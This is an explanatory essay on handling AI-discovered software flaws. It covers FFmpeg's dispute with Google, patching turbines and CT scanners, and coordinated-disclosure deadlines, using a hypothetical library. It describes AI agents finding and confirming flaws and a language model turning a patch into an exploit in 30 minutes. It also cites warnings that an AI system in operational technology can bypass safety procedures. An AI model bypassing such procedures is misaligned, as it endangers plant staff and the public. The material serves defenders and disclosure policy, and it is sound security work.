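Baker still has to decide whether two weeks without a records office is worse than the remaining risk, and that depends on what the office does in those weeks. She is more likely to sign without reading if the form is already filled in, so the tool could leave the "remaining risk" field empty for her to complete after talking to the IT staff. It also shouldn't be able to extend its own deadlines. If she misses the review on 14 December, the acceptance should lapse and the flaw should go back into the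 queue.

### FFmpeg's quarrel with Google

The flaw in Roy's ticket also led to a public argument about whether volunteers must fix flaws that a rich company finds. Volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found the flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a LucasArts video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. In late October FFmpeg asked on X whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix it.

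Parts of the story were garbled, but the flaw was real, and the age of the game is a poor reason to ignore it because the attacker chooses the file. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), FFmpeg can trigger the flaw just by probing whether a file is in this format. A website that accepts video uploads could therefore be at risk even if none of its users has heard of the game. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, calls the bug "medium-impact", but Google scored it 8.7. CISA recorded no exploitation, judged that attackers couldn't automate an attack, and rated the possible impact as total. Under the directive's table, those findings mean fixing the flaw within 14 days on an exposed server and at the next upgrade on an internal one.

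The volunteers had also fixed the flaw before the argument. On 21 August 2025, Niedermayer (2025) proposed one repair in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, and the project adopted a different one by Lauss (2025), *avcodec/sanm*, the same day. FFmpeg's "CVE slop" post came ten weeks later.

Under its new disclosure policy, Google announces a flaw's existence within a week of reporting it, without technical details, and the 90-day deadline is unchanged (PiunikaWeb (2025)). Critics also overstated this policy. Jacobs writes that it makes researchers disclose vulnerabilities within a week of discovery.

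But the complaint about workload was justified. In *fuzzer and security issues*, on 6 August, Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open security vulnerabilities reported by a fuzzing service, noted that Big Sleep's reports were now arriving too, and named the stream of security issues as one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late.

Google's defenders answer that Google didn't create the flaws, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon have found them. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argues that publishing them serves the public even if it burdens maintainers for a while. These are good arguments for finding flaws and publishing them. But FFmpeg's wide use doesn't make its developers responsible for fixing it, as some defenders claim. The developers gave their code away, and other people's decision to depend on it can't oblige them to work evenings. Mark Atwood, who used to handle Amazon's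 relations with FFmpeg, had to keep reminding colleagues that "they are not a vendor".

Pressure on maintainers can also leave users less safe if it drives them to quit, because serious flaws are then harder to get fixed. Nick Wellnhofer stepped down from maintaining libxml2, a library in nearly every browser and operating system, citing the many minor security reports and the lack of pay.

FFmpeg's supporters want finders to send patches. Anthropic did so in April 2026 for a 16-year-old flaw, and FFmpeg thanked it publicly. Asked why it wasn't angry about sloppy AI contributions, the project replied, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans" (PiunikaWeb (2026)). But a patch may save less work than it seems to. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) agrees that such reports rarely contain fixes, but at curl, assessing each report takes hours to days, while fixing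 the flaw is usually quick. Paying someone to check the findings would help more. Anthropic had the security firm Ada Logics check another FFmpeg finding before passing it on. Checking and time in the queue took 47 days, and FFmpeg released a patch nine days after it received the report, according to the dates in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE* (2026).

In October 2026 Google itself stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in the bounty programme for its open-source software, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The cases aren't equivalent, because Big Sleep's finding was valid, but if Google may stop accepting reports when its reviewers can't keep up, volunteers surely may too.

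FFmpeg's volunteers don't have to fix what Google reports. If they decide not to, they should say so, because users can't protect themselves from a flaw they think someone is fixing. Google has a stronger reason than most finders to send a patch or money, since it uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube. Companies that put FFmpeg in their products can also leave out decoders they don't need, as JFrog suggested for the decoder involved in PixelSmash. A company that had built its copy without the Smush decoder could have issued a VEX statement in August 2025, giving "vulnerable code not present" as the justification, instead of shipping an update.

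## Patching decisions in industrial and medical equipment

A power station near the hospital also uses Framelet, to load diagrams and camera pictures on its control room screens. Staff use the same screens to monitor a gas turbine's temperature and speed and to change its output. The hospital can take a scanning server offline for an hour, but the power station can't safely run its turbine without the screens, so it would have to stop the turbine to install the new version.

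The control room's computers are operational technology, meaning computers that control physical processes. Medical equipment such as CT scanners raises many of the same problems.

### Why this equipment is hard to patch

The control system's maker tested it with particular versions of Windows, Framelet and everything else on the machine. If the station updates any of these itself, the maker may refuse to support the system, and nobody will have checked that the screens still show the right temperatures, so the station usually waits for the maker to test and approve the new version, which can take months.

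The equipment also outlasts support for its software. A turbine can run for thirty years, much longer than Microsoft supports a version of Windows, and sometimes the equipment's maker goes out of business. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout examined the built-in software of a wireless access point whose maker no longer exists. Forescout found seven flaws specific to that device, including an administrator login that the owner can't change. Nobody is left to write a patch, so anyone still using the device has to isolate or replace it.

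Few operators have a realistic copy of their system to test on. The station can test an update on a simulator or a spare controller, but these tests may not show whether the new screens respond too slowly when two thousand real sensors send data at once.

Even looking for flaws can cause damage. NIST's guide to securing operational technology describes how a network scan that only checked which machines were switched on made a nine-foot robotic arm swing round. Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* recommends relying mainly on listening to the messages that devices already send each other. Nozomi sells products that do this, but the advice is sound. As Nozomi acknowledges, though, listening reveals only what crosses the network.

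A crash also matters more here than in most software. curl's developers expect applications to survive one, but if the control room's screens crash, the staff may have to stop the turbine, so they shouldn't dismiss a flaw just because all it can do is cause a crash.

### What AI tools have found in control equipment

Forescout's access point was part of a larger study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Industrial, medical and network equipment contains them, often without the owner's knowledge. The researchers combined Claude models with ordinary code scanners and 32 scanning rules based on their earlier investigations. The AI agents checked whether an attacker could reach each suspicious piece of code, then tried to run it and trigger the flaw.

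| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Candidates after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 99 |
| Of those, previously unknown | 66 |
| Known vulnerabilities found again | 33 of 82 |

About a third of the candidates were real, and the system missed 60% of the known vulnerabilities. It was best at finding memory errors like Framelet's and worse at finding mistakes of logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict.

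The analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier Forescout project. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the 90 hours exclude the work of building the tool, and seven of the ten stacks had already been part of the earlier project. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* puts the cost of the code inspection at $935, or $2.58 per initial finding. That is about $9 per confirmed vulnerability, which an attacker could also afford.

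Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions. The other 12 were presumably gone from those versions, but that doesn't help a plant whose controllers contain a ten-year-old copy of the software. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three of its product lines. Other makers are still investigating, so their customers have to wait to learn whether their equipment is affected.

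In October 2026 an AI agent called Cipher found four flaws in EPICS, control software used by about 90 scientific and industrial projects, including particle accelerators and fusion experiments. According to Al Bayan's *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات*, the search and checks took 3 hours and 49 minutes, and the worst flaw scored 9.8. Version 7.0.11 fixes all four, but a laboratory still has to find a time to install it and may have to interrupt an expensive experiment. Al Bayan points out that nobody has reported an attack using these flaws, and that an attacker would first need access to the affected service.

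### Sorting flaws into now, next and never

The station first needs to know what equipment and software it has. CISA (2025) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tell operators to keep a "definitive record" of their operational technology, drawing on inventories and manufacturers' lists of software components. Without those component lists, the station's staff wouldn't know that their screens contain Framelet.

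Dragos, an industrial security company, sorts flaws into three groups: "now" flaws need immediate action, "next" flaws can be patched during the next maintenance period or the equipment protected in some other way, and "never" flaws don't justify any work. For 2025, Dragos' *Launched* (2026) classed 3% of flaws as "now", 71% as "next" and 27% as "never", which add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. The company's press release, Dragos (2026), gives 2% for "now" without explaining the difference. Both figures are close to the 1% of flaws that CISA found needed a fix within three days at one federal agency, though CISA used a different method.

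A flaw can belong in the "never" group because an attacker gains nothing from it. Many industrial devices use old protocols such as Modbus, which has no way to check who sent a command. If the turbine's controller accepts commands from any computer on its network, an attacker on that network can send it a command to stop, so patching a flaw that works only from the same network would make little difference.

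Published advisories are often a poor basis for deciding what to patch. Dragos judged that 25% of the severity scores it reviewed were wrong, and found that about a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor a mitigation. Dragos benefits from the second finding because it sells the missing advice, but operators can easily check whether an advisory contains a remedy.

The NCSC generally advises updating by default. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reported in 2024 that it suggests updating internet-facing software within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week. A power station that can patch its control room only when the turbine stops can't meet that schedule. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* summarises the NCSC's advice on the expected wave of AI-found flaws, which is to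 start with the devices at the edge of the network and work inwards. The station can do this by patching its firewall and remote-access gateway within days, making it less dangerous to leave the control room unpatched until the turbine next stops. For equipment that no longer gets updates, the NCSC advises replacing it or paying to bring it back into support.

CISA's Directive 26-04 also covers operational technology that belongs to federal agencies' information systems, according to Nozomi. But none of its four questions is about what the equipment controls. Parsons argues in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that severity scores are only a guide, and that security staff have to work with the plant's engineers and put safety first.

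### Comparing a six-month wait with an immediate stop

Suppose the station plans to stop the turbine for maintenance in six months. An attacker who took over the screens could cause $50 million of damage, and the staff put the chance of that at 0.05% a month. The expected loss from waiting is

0.0005 × 6 × $50 million = $150,000

Stopping the turbine now would cost $400,000 in lost electricity. There is also a 1% chance that the update fails in a way that costs $10 million, perhaps by damaging the turbine during the restart. The expected cost of patching now is

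$400,000 + 0.01 × $10 million = $500,000

So the station should wait. Now suppose a maintenance contractor can send camera pictures to the control room over the internet, and the monthly risk is 1%. Waiting then costs $3 million, and the station should stop the turbine. The decision changes because of the exposure, since the flaw and its severity score are the same in both cases.

The station could also block pictures from outside until the maintenance stop. If this costs $20,000 and removes 90% of the risk, it is the cheapest choice in both cases:

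| | Risk of 0.05% a month | Risk of 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | $150,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Patch now | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Block outside pictures and wait | $35,000 | $320,000 |

The 90% figure could easily be too high. At the higher risk level, blocking has to remove at least 84% of the risk to be cheaper than patching at once, and it won't remove that much if the contractor can also plug in a laptop. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments, so the staff should test the block instead of trusting the network diagram. Forescout also advises switching off unneeded services, such as old file-transfer and remote-login functions.

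The table assumes that a failed update costs almost nothing during planned maintenance, when the turbine is already stopped and the engineers have time to undo the change. If a failure during maintenance would cost as much as one now, the $100,000 should appear in every row. The table also counts damage only in money. If an attack or a failed update could injure someone, the station needs a limit on that risk that applies no matter how much money exceeding it would save.

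### Estimating a risk nobody can measure

Nobody knows whether the monthly risk is 0.05% or 1%. Fortunately, the staff don't need an exact figure. In the simple choice between waiting and patching, the costs are equal when the monthly risk is

$500,000 / (6 × $50 million) = 0.17%

so they need to decide only which side of 0.17% they are on.

A survey by SANS Institute (2025), a security training organisation, gives a very rough starting point. Of more than 330 people working in industrial security, 21.5% said their organisation had had an incident in the past year. About four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations, which gives a rate of disruptive incidents of about 8.6% a year, or 0.75% a month. That rate covers every cause and mostly losses much smaller than $50 million, so the risk from one flaw at an average plant should be well below it. However, the average is a poor guide to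 the risk at a station whose control room accepts files from the internet.

If the staff's honest estimate ranges from 0.02% to 0.5%, more meetings to refine it probably won't help. They would do better to find out who can send a picture to the control room, and then let fewer people do so.

The risk can also change during the wait. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI to target Siemens industrial controllers in critical sectors (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). Suppose a similar warning about the station's screens arrives after three months and raises the estimate to 1% a month. Waiting the other three months would cost $1.5 million, so the station should now stop the turbine or block the pictures, even though waiting was right at first.

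Staff also have to watch for attacks during those months. In 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated, the first sign was an operational problem the staff couldn't explain. Yet 82% of organisations had no clear rule for when such a problem should lead to a security investigation. Intruders have also copied alarm data and settings to learn what makes a process shut down. Jay Gazlay of CISA thinks every operator of a critical system should know what data leaves it, according to MeriTalk. If the turbine's alarm list goes to an unfamiliar address, the staff shouldn't wait for maintenance to respond.

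### The 35-day rule for electricity

The US electricity industry has a binding patching standard, CIP-007, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves. Version 6 still applies. In 2026 FERC approved a set of revised standards that take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revised standards make it easier to run several virtual machines on one computer. They also include an exception for systems that can't meet a requirement, and FERC (2026) was satisfied that the exception provides for oversight and alternative protection.

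Under version 6, an operator must check at least once every 35 calendar days whether newly released security patches apply to its equipment, according to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026). Texas RE monitors compliance in most of Texas. The operator then has another 35 days to install each patch that applies or to write a dated plan for reducing the risk.

If the maker releases the Framelet update the day after a check, the station could take 70 days to install it or write the plan. To comply without stopping the turbine early, the station could plan to block outside pictures at once and install the update in six months, as long as it keeps to those dates. A designated senior manager or a delegate must approve any extension.

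The rule has two gaps that matter for AI-found flaws. The clock starts only when someone releases a patch, so publishing a flaw that has no patch doesn't start it. The duty to track patches covers only equipment that can be updated and has a source of updates, which leaves out Forescout's orphaned access point. The successor, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, also exempts companies that have no systems of high or medium importance to the grid. Attackers used a BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, so a station that does only what the standard requires could be far too slow to protect the edge of its network.

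An AI tool could compare new patches with the station's inventory every day instead of every 35 days. Texas RE suggests peer review of the evaluations. The reviewer should include some of the patches that the tool ruled out, because nobody will otherwise look again at a patch wrongly marked as not applicable.

### Medical devices

If the hospital's CT scanner also contains Framelet, hospital staff shouldn't replace the library themselves, even though they have already updated the document-scanning servers. One of the AI patches that Zhang and colleagues examined gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colour, which would be a nuisance on a scanned letter but could hide a tumour on a CT image. The scanner's maker has to test the new version with the whole scanner.

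US law puts the main duties on the maker. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to connected devices that makers have submitted to the Food and Drug Administration since late March 2023, so a scanner from 2015 may fall outside it. Makers must have a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities and must list the device's software components. They must also provide updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks and on a regular cycle for other unacceptable flaws.

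The FDA generally doesn't need to approve a change that only improves security, though manufacturers sometimes blame it for delays. Its 2016 guidance also waives a reporting duty, under certain conditions, for a manufacturer that warns customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60. "Uncontrolled" means the remaining risk of harm to patients is unacceptable.

In the meantime, the hospital can restrict the scanner to accepting files only from the machines that need to send them. It should ask the maker whether this would interfere with remote servicing. A nurse or radiographer should say what happens to emergency patients while the scanner restarts. When buying its next scanner, the hospital can follow Forescout's advice and require the supplier to state how long it will provide updates.

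### What the model doesn't know about the plant

Given the station's documents, an AI tool could calculate the costs in the table and recommend restarting the main cooling pump's controller tonight, since the drawings show a backup pump. But the documents wouldn't show that the maintenance crew took the backup's motor in March to repair something else. Nozomi similarly points out that a company could probably restart every other server in a data centre without trouble, but in a plant someone has to find out what each machine depends on and what depends on it.

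CISA and its partners have warned about AI in operational technology more generally. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a model of the process can become less accurate over time, and an AI system can bypass a safety procedure. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance also calls for training so that staff don't rely on AI too much. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal adds that language models are too unpredictable and hard to explain to take the lead in safety decisions.

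Much of the missing information isn't in any document, so giving the tool more files will only partly help. The tool can draft the comparison and list its assumptions, such as that a backup pump works, but someone then has to check them in person.

### Who signs

The plant engineer should certify that the turbine can stop and restart on the chosen date, and that staff can run the plant by hand if the screens fail. The safety officer has to confirm that neither updating nor waiting will disable an alarm or an emergency shutdown, and should be able to refuse even if the expected cost is acceptable. The equipment maker certifies that it has tested this version of Framelet with this model of control system. Its approval doesn't cover changes the station has made since, so the engineer has to list those.

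The manager responsible for the station accepts the $50 million risk, and none of the three should decide alone whether to take it. The decision goes into the same kind of record that the hospital keeps for its archive server. If the maker no longer exists, its line in the record stays empty because the engineer can't fill it in by guessing, and the station should isolate the equipment and start pricing a replacement.

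## Deciding whom to tell, when, and how much

The hospital and the power station can't do anything about the Framelet flaw until somebody tells them, and the researcher who found it has the first say in when that happens. She could publish everything tonight, write only to the two volunteers, or warn the server company as well. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

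### Why finders keep a secret and set a date

If she publishes tonight, attackers can use the flaw tomorrow and the hospital will have no fix to install. Keeping the flaw secret gives the volunteers time to write a fix and the server company time to ship it. But a vendor has little reason to hurry over a flaw its customers don't know about, so the researcher also sets a date on which she will publish, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The deadline works only if the vendor believes her, so finders must occasionally publish a flaw that has no fix.

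In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish new vulnerabilities within 45 days, whether or not patches were ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). It still uses this deadline, which it considers tough for a large organisation, and doubts that a shorter one would help. One reason it publishes unfixed flaws is that, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible disclosure often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act.

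Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, popularised the 90-day disclosure deadline and later relaxed it. It added a 14-day grace period after a dispute over its publication of unfixed Apple and Microsoft flaws, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. In 2021 it began giving users another 30 days to install a patch before publishing the details, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

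### The policies at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both did the opposite within three days of each other. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, and the finders' policies, including Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

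| Finder | Deadline if there is no fix | Full details if there is a fix | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days after the patch | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days after the patch | Agreed dates for software that is hard to update |
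| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | The same date | Rare exceptions for hardware |
| OpenAI | None fixed | Usually when the vendor consents | Open-ended |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The same date | Longer if a standard or the core of an operating system has to change |

All four can move faster once attackers are using a flaw. Anthropic, for example, aims for a patch or mitigation within seven days.

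If Framelet's volunteers released their fix 20 days after the researcher's message, CERT/CC would publish the details on day 45, Anthropic on about day 65 under its current policy, and Project Zero on day 90. The server company and the hospital would therefore have 25, 45 or 70 days to update before the details became public. When the publication date is fixed, each day sooner that the volunteers release the fix gives users another day to update. But a 30-day deadline from Project Zero would leave users only 10 days, whereas Anthropic's new policy would still give them 30.

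Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicts itself. He quotes one passage saying that Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, and another saying that it waits 45 days after the patch. The passages are consistent if Anthropic announces the flaw first and holds back only the full technical details, but vendors shouldn't have to work that out. Garrity also counted ten findings that Anthropic hadn't revealed after more than 90 days. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the deadline. The extension was considerate, but other vendors may now expect the same.

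OpenAI keeps reports private by default. It may publish without consent if the vendor can't be reached, hasn't acted "with appropriate diligence", or is unlikely to. A vendor with a difficult repair isn't forced to release a bad fix, but neither a slow vendor nor its customers can tell how much delay is too much.

### When several people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else discovers it. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet. A flaw like this is probably easier to find than most, so eleven finders won't be typical, but a single attacker among them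 would be enough to put users at risk.

Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which gives a rough idea of how common rediscovery is in open-source code. The 18 equal about 9% of the 202 findings that Garrity counted as fixed in September. The true rate could be higher, because the 18 exclude flaws that others had found but nobody had fixed, or lower, because some of the patches may have removed a flaw by accident. In another case, AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

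Linux had the worst case of the spring, in which an embargo failed without any participant having to break it. In late April, Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan, which gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a related kernel flaw, Dirty Frag. He had agreed a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions, the companies and projects that package Linux, so that they could all prepare patches. But other people had found the same kind of flaw independently and published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

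If a second report of the width flaw reaches Framelet's volunteers in the first week, they should tell both researchers and agree on an earlier date. Only the volunteers can do this, because neither researcher knows about the other. They should also be careful where they paste the reports, because some public AI services train later models on customers' text, and those models might help a stranger find the same flaw.

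### When a patch shows attackers what to attack

The work of turning a patch into an attack also used to protect users. After React, a library for building websites, released several security patches, Anand compared the old and new code and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. This used to take experienced people days. Anand is experienced, so a novice would probably take longer, and one example doesn't show what happens with harder flaws. But attackers took only four days to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw, so it is hard to assume they will wait a month.

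Project Zero now assumes that attackers can use a patch as soon as it is published, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model", so it dropped the extra 30 days. If attackers can read the patch, withholding the written explanation mostly keeps it from defenders, who could use it to write detection rules or judge how urgent the update is. Project Zero also worries that the delay gives people a false sense of secrecy.

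Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing a written explanation of the flaw. The wait can stop attackers who need that explanation, and it harms defenders less if the advisory already lists the affected versions and a mitigation. It would achieve almost nothing for Framelet's one-line patch.

### How many reports maintainers can absorb

Anyone who sets a deadline also assumes that the recipient could meet it by working harder. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others wanted everything at once, and by then Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted findings at maintainers' request. During an earlier collaboration with Mozilla, Claude produced fifty more crashing inputs while three Anthropic researchers validated one Firefox flaw and filed it with a proposed patch. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to submit its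 findings in bulk without validating each one. Two volunteers usually can't handle that many unvalidated reports the way a browser maker with paid engineers and its own testing machines can.

The queue has grown since May, even though Anthropic is reporting many more findings.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
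| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports, projects and patches come from a mailing-list summary of Anthropic's dashboard, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself. In June Garrity estimated that clearing the backlog at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years. In the following months Anthropic's models produced roughly four new candidates for each additional finding the company reported. Many candidates will be false or duplicates, but the real ones are flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about.

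Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Presumably most were in the partners' own products, so in those cases the finder was also the vendor and didn't need a disclosure date.

### Shorter, longer or flexible deadlines

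Supporters of short deadlines argue that attackers already work to a short deadline of their own. Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys says Project Zero has "removed the snooze button", and that the alternative "was letting attackers set the deadline". Qualys has an interest in faster patching because it sells patching software, but Project Zero has better evidence. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero engineer Natalie Silvanovich says volunteer projects took less than 30 days to fix all but one of the flaws the team reported to them in 2026, and the other took 31.

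The researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Josh Bressers, who runs coordinated disclosure at VulnCheck, thinks teams are well past the point where they can simply patch faster. VulnCheck itself gives vendors 120 days. The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised three objections to a sudden change:

1. Attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to repair faster.
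2. Vendors would fix Project Zero's findings before more severe ones from people with no deadline.
3. Vendors that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero phased in the change partly to answer the first objection. The second will remain in 2028.

Whether a shorter deadline makes users safer depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw anyway, and how often vendors finish in time. Suppose a vendor would normally fix a flaw on day 60. Under a 30-day deadline, it sometimes manages to fix the flaw on day 30. Otherwise the finder publishes on day 30 and users still have to wait until day 60. If attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any day and take *a* days on average, then the average number of days for which they know about it before a fix on day *T* is

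T − a × (1 − e<sup>−T/a</sup>)

| Average time for attackers to find it | Exposure if fixed on day 30 | Exposure if secret until a fix on day 60 | Exposure if published on day 30 and fixed on day 60 | Share of fixes that must meet the short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6 days | 2.4 days | 30.6 days | 94% |
| 180 days | 2.4 days | 9.0 days | 32.4 days | 78% |
| 30 days | 11.0 days | 34.1 days | 41.0 days | 23% |

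The last column gives the share at which the two deadlines leave users equally exposed. A 30-day deadline was a bad idea when attackers needed years to find a flaw, unless nearly every vendor met it. If attackers need only a month, the deadline helps even when most vendors miss it. The calculation assumes that every attacker reads the publication at once and every user installs the fix at once, and nobody has measured *a*. Still, how quickly attackers find flaws matters just as much as whether vendors can meet the deadline, which is the subject of most of the public debate.

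Silvanovich's figures suggest that vendors can meet the deadline, at least for reports like hers. Project Zero files only flaws with a demonstrated security impact, and even now it finds only several a week in a target. By November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard, though some of those reports were only days old. A volunteer who can fix one good report in 30 days may not be able to fix twelve in the same time.

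Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting dates because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The table supports this, since a more severe flaw makes each day of exposure worse in every column and leaves the last column unchanged. Anthropic's two deadlines make more sense for maintainers who can't fix everything in a month, because they encourage maintainers to fix the serious flaws first, but they also give everyone a reason to dispute the severity rating.

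Fixed dates that apply to everybody also let outsiders check whether a company that finds flaws gives itself more time to fix its own, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's case-by-case approach. Ian McKellar, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products, and that Project Zero's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard. About half of the flaws then on Project Zero's list were in Google's own products.

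### Who else needs to know before publication

The "upstream patch gap" is Project Zero's term for the delay between a supplier's fix and its inclusion in other companies' products, such as the hospital's servers. Google tries to shorten this gap by announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them (Willis, 2025). One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows only that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the 90 days end on 28 January.

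Willis expected this to give attackers no material help. That is easy to accept for macOS, which is enormous, but Framelet is a small library, and an attacker who learned that it had an unfixed flaw could scan all of it with an AI tool for a few dollars. A finder could reasonably announce flaws in large products but privately warn the companies that use a small one.

CERT/CC shares vulnerability information with trusted people who can contribute to a solution. These may include vendors whose products aren't vulnerable and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Each extra recipient could leak the information. If 50 people each independently have a 1% chance of leaking it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). The researcher should therefore tell the server company, which has an update to prepare, but has little reason to tell every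 hospital before the hospitals can do anything about it.

VulnCheck may give its customers details of a flaw while the vendor is still working on the patch. This gives them time to protect themselves, but people who aren't customers, such as Framelet's other users, stay exposed and uninformed. Confidentiality can also keep useful warnings from people who need them. Glasswing partners originally asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic loosened the terms so that they could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The mythos black box opens*.

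### A finder with 500 confirmed flaws

Suppose a company's staff have confirmed 500 flaws that its AI tool found. Two hundred are in one browser, which has a paid security team, and the other 300 are spread across 90 smaller projects. One of these projects, Framelet, has twelve of the flaws. Its volunteers have six hours a week between them. They need three hours to check each flaw and perhaps three more to repair it, so they can deal with one a week.

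If the company sends all twelve reports today with a 30-day deadline, the volunteers will have fixed four flaws when it publishes the other eight. If it sends one a week, they can fix each flaw within a week of hearing about it. They finish the twelfth on day 84 in both cases, so the deadline doesn't speed up the fixes. But with weekly reports, the company knows about some flaws for up to eleven weeks before it tells the volunteers. It should tell them at the start how many flaws there are and how serious they are, send the worst first, and let them choose the pace. They may decide to switch off a dangerous image format until they have caught up, or ask the server company for help.

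Anthropic already tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, but exempts flaws that attackers are using. The browser's security team could receive the 200 browser flaws almost immediately if it wants them.

The company should begin with flaws that outsiders can reach and that would do the most damage. It should also estimate how easily others could find each flaw, for example by running a cheap public model on the same code ten times. If a flaw turns up in eight of those runs, someone else has probably found it too. A flaw that an expensive model found only once can more safely wait.

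**Batching.** Flaws with the same cause belong in one report. If Framelet's width error affects three image formats, a public fix for one would lead attackers to the other two. The same applies when many projects have copied the same faulty code. Anthropic aims to warn all of them before the finding becomes public. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) expects that finders will eventually have to automate reports and fixes for very common types of flaw, because there are too many to report by hand. CNCF tells bug finders not to automate their reports, and for now that is the better rule, since most flaws need somebody who can answer the maintainer's questions.

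The company should usually attach a patch it has tested, because even a clumsy one shows the maintainer what the finder thinks is wrong. Anthropic labels each candidate patch with its origin and offers to work on a proper version. A maintainer may prefer to write a new one, and the company shouldn't treat that as a delay.

Maintainers should get everything, including the doctored image. If the company has to publish before there is a fix, users need the affected versions, a mitigation and the signs of an attack, but not the image. Leaving it out will slow down some attackers, though probably not for long, since a model can often rebuild it from a good description.

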